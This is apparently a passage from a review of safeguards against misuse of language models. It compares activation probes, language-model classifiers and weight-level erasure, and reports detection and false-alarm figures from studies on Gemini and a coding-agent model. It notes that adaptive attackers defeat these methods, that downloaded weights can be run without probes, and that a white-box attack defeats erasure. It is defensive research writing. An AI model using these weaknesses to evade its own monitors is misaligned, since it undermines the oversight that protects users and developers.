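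The selected probe was about ten times as likely to flag a harmless security prompt as an ordinary coding prompt. A full language model reading the text did even worse on the security prompts, so the difficulty isn't unique to activations. The percentages imply small samples of about 149 prompts and 61 conversations.

Some of these errors result from how Kramár and colleagues chose to set the threshold. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 25 times worse than one on a harmless security prompt. This choice mainly affects security researchers, and most users never notice it.

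The selected probe scores short windows of tokens and uses the highest score. This mattered most for very long inputs, where averaging dilutes a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The averaged linear probe missed 99.1% of such attacks, while the selected probe missed 3.0%. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Using the probe for most prompts and sending the 8% it was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. None of these methods did much against attackers who adapt to the defence.

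#### A probe for coding agents

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues reported a similar gap between ordinary and security-related requests. Their probe reads the activations of Beam, a model from Reflection AI, and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which a model uses software tools, so it could learn where in a session the harm occurs.

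The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions and flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At the same threshold, it flagged 5.7% of 750 harmless security requests, while three language-model classifiers flagged between 2.3% and 3.3%. With 64 simultaneous users, the model's text generation speed fell by 4.8% when the probe shared its processor and by 0.6% when the probe had its own.

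Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. With the probe, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so this test has the same weakness as Zou and colleagues' comparison.

### Where erasure could still be useful

Reading activations still requires separating harmful from safe ones. A probe can mistake a harmless question for a harmful one, but this is easier to correct than a similar mistake caused by erasure. A company can quickly raise the probe's threshold, use a different one for vetted security researchers, or send doubtful cases to a second model. Erasure builds the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones into the weights, so changing it requires retraining.

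That arrangement works only if the company controls the computer that runs the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the probe or the steering step. Erasure is built into the weights, so downloaded copies keep it, but Schwinn and Geisler's white-box attack shows that it doesn't reliably protect them either.

Cunningham and colleagues, writing about Claude, and Kramár and colleagues, writing about Gemini, describe safeguards that use probes and separate classifiers rather than erasure. Cunningham and colleagues mention circuit breakers only as related research. Other models may still use erasure, since a developer can train it in without announcing it and a user would see only a refusal.
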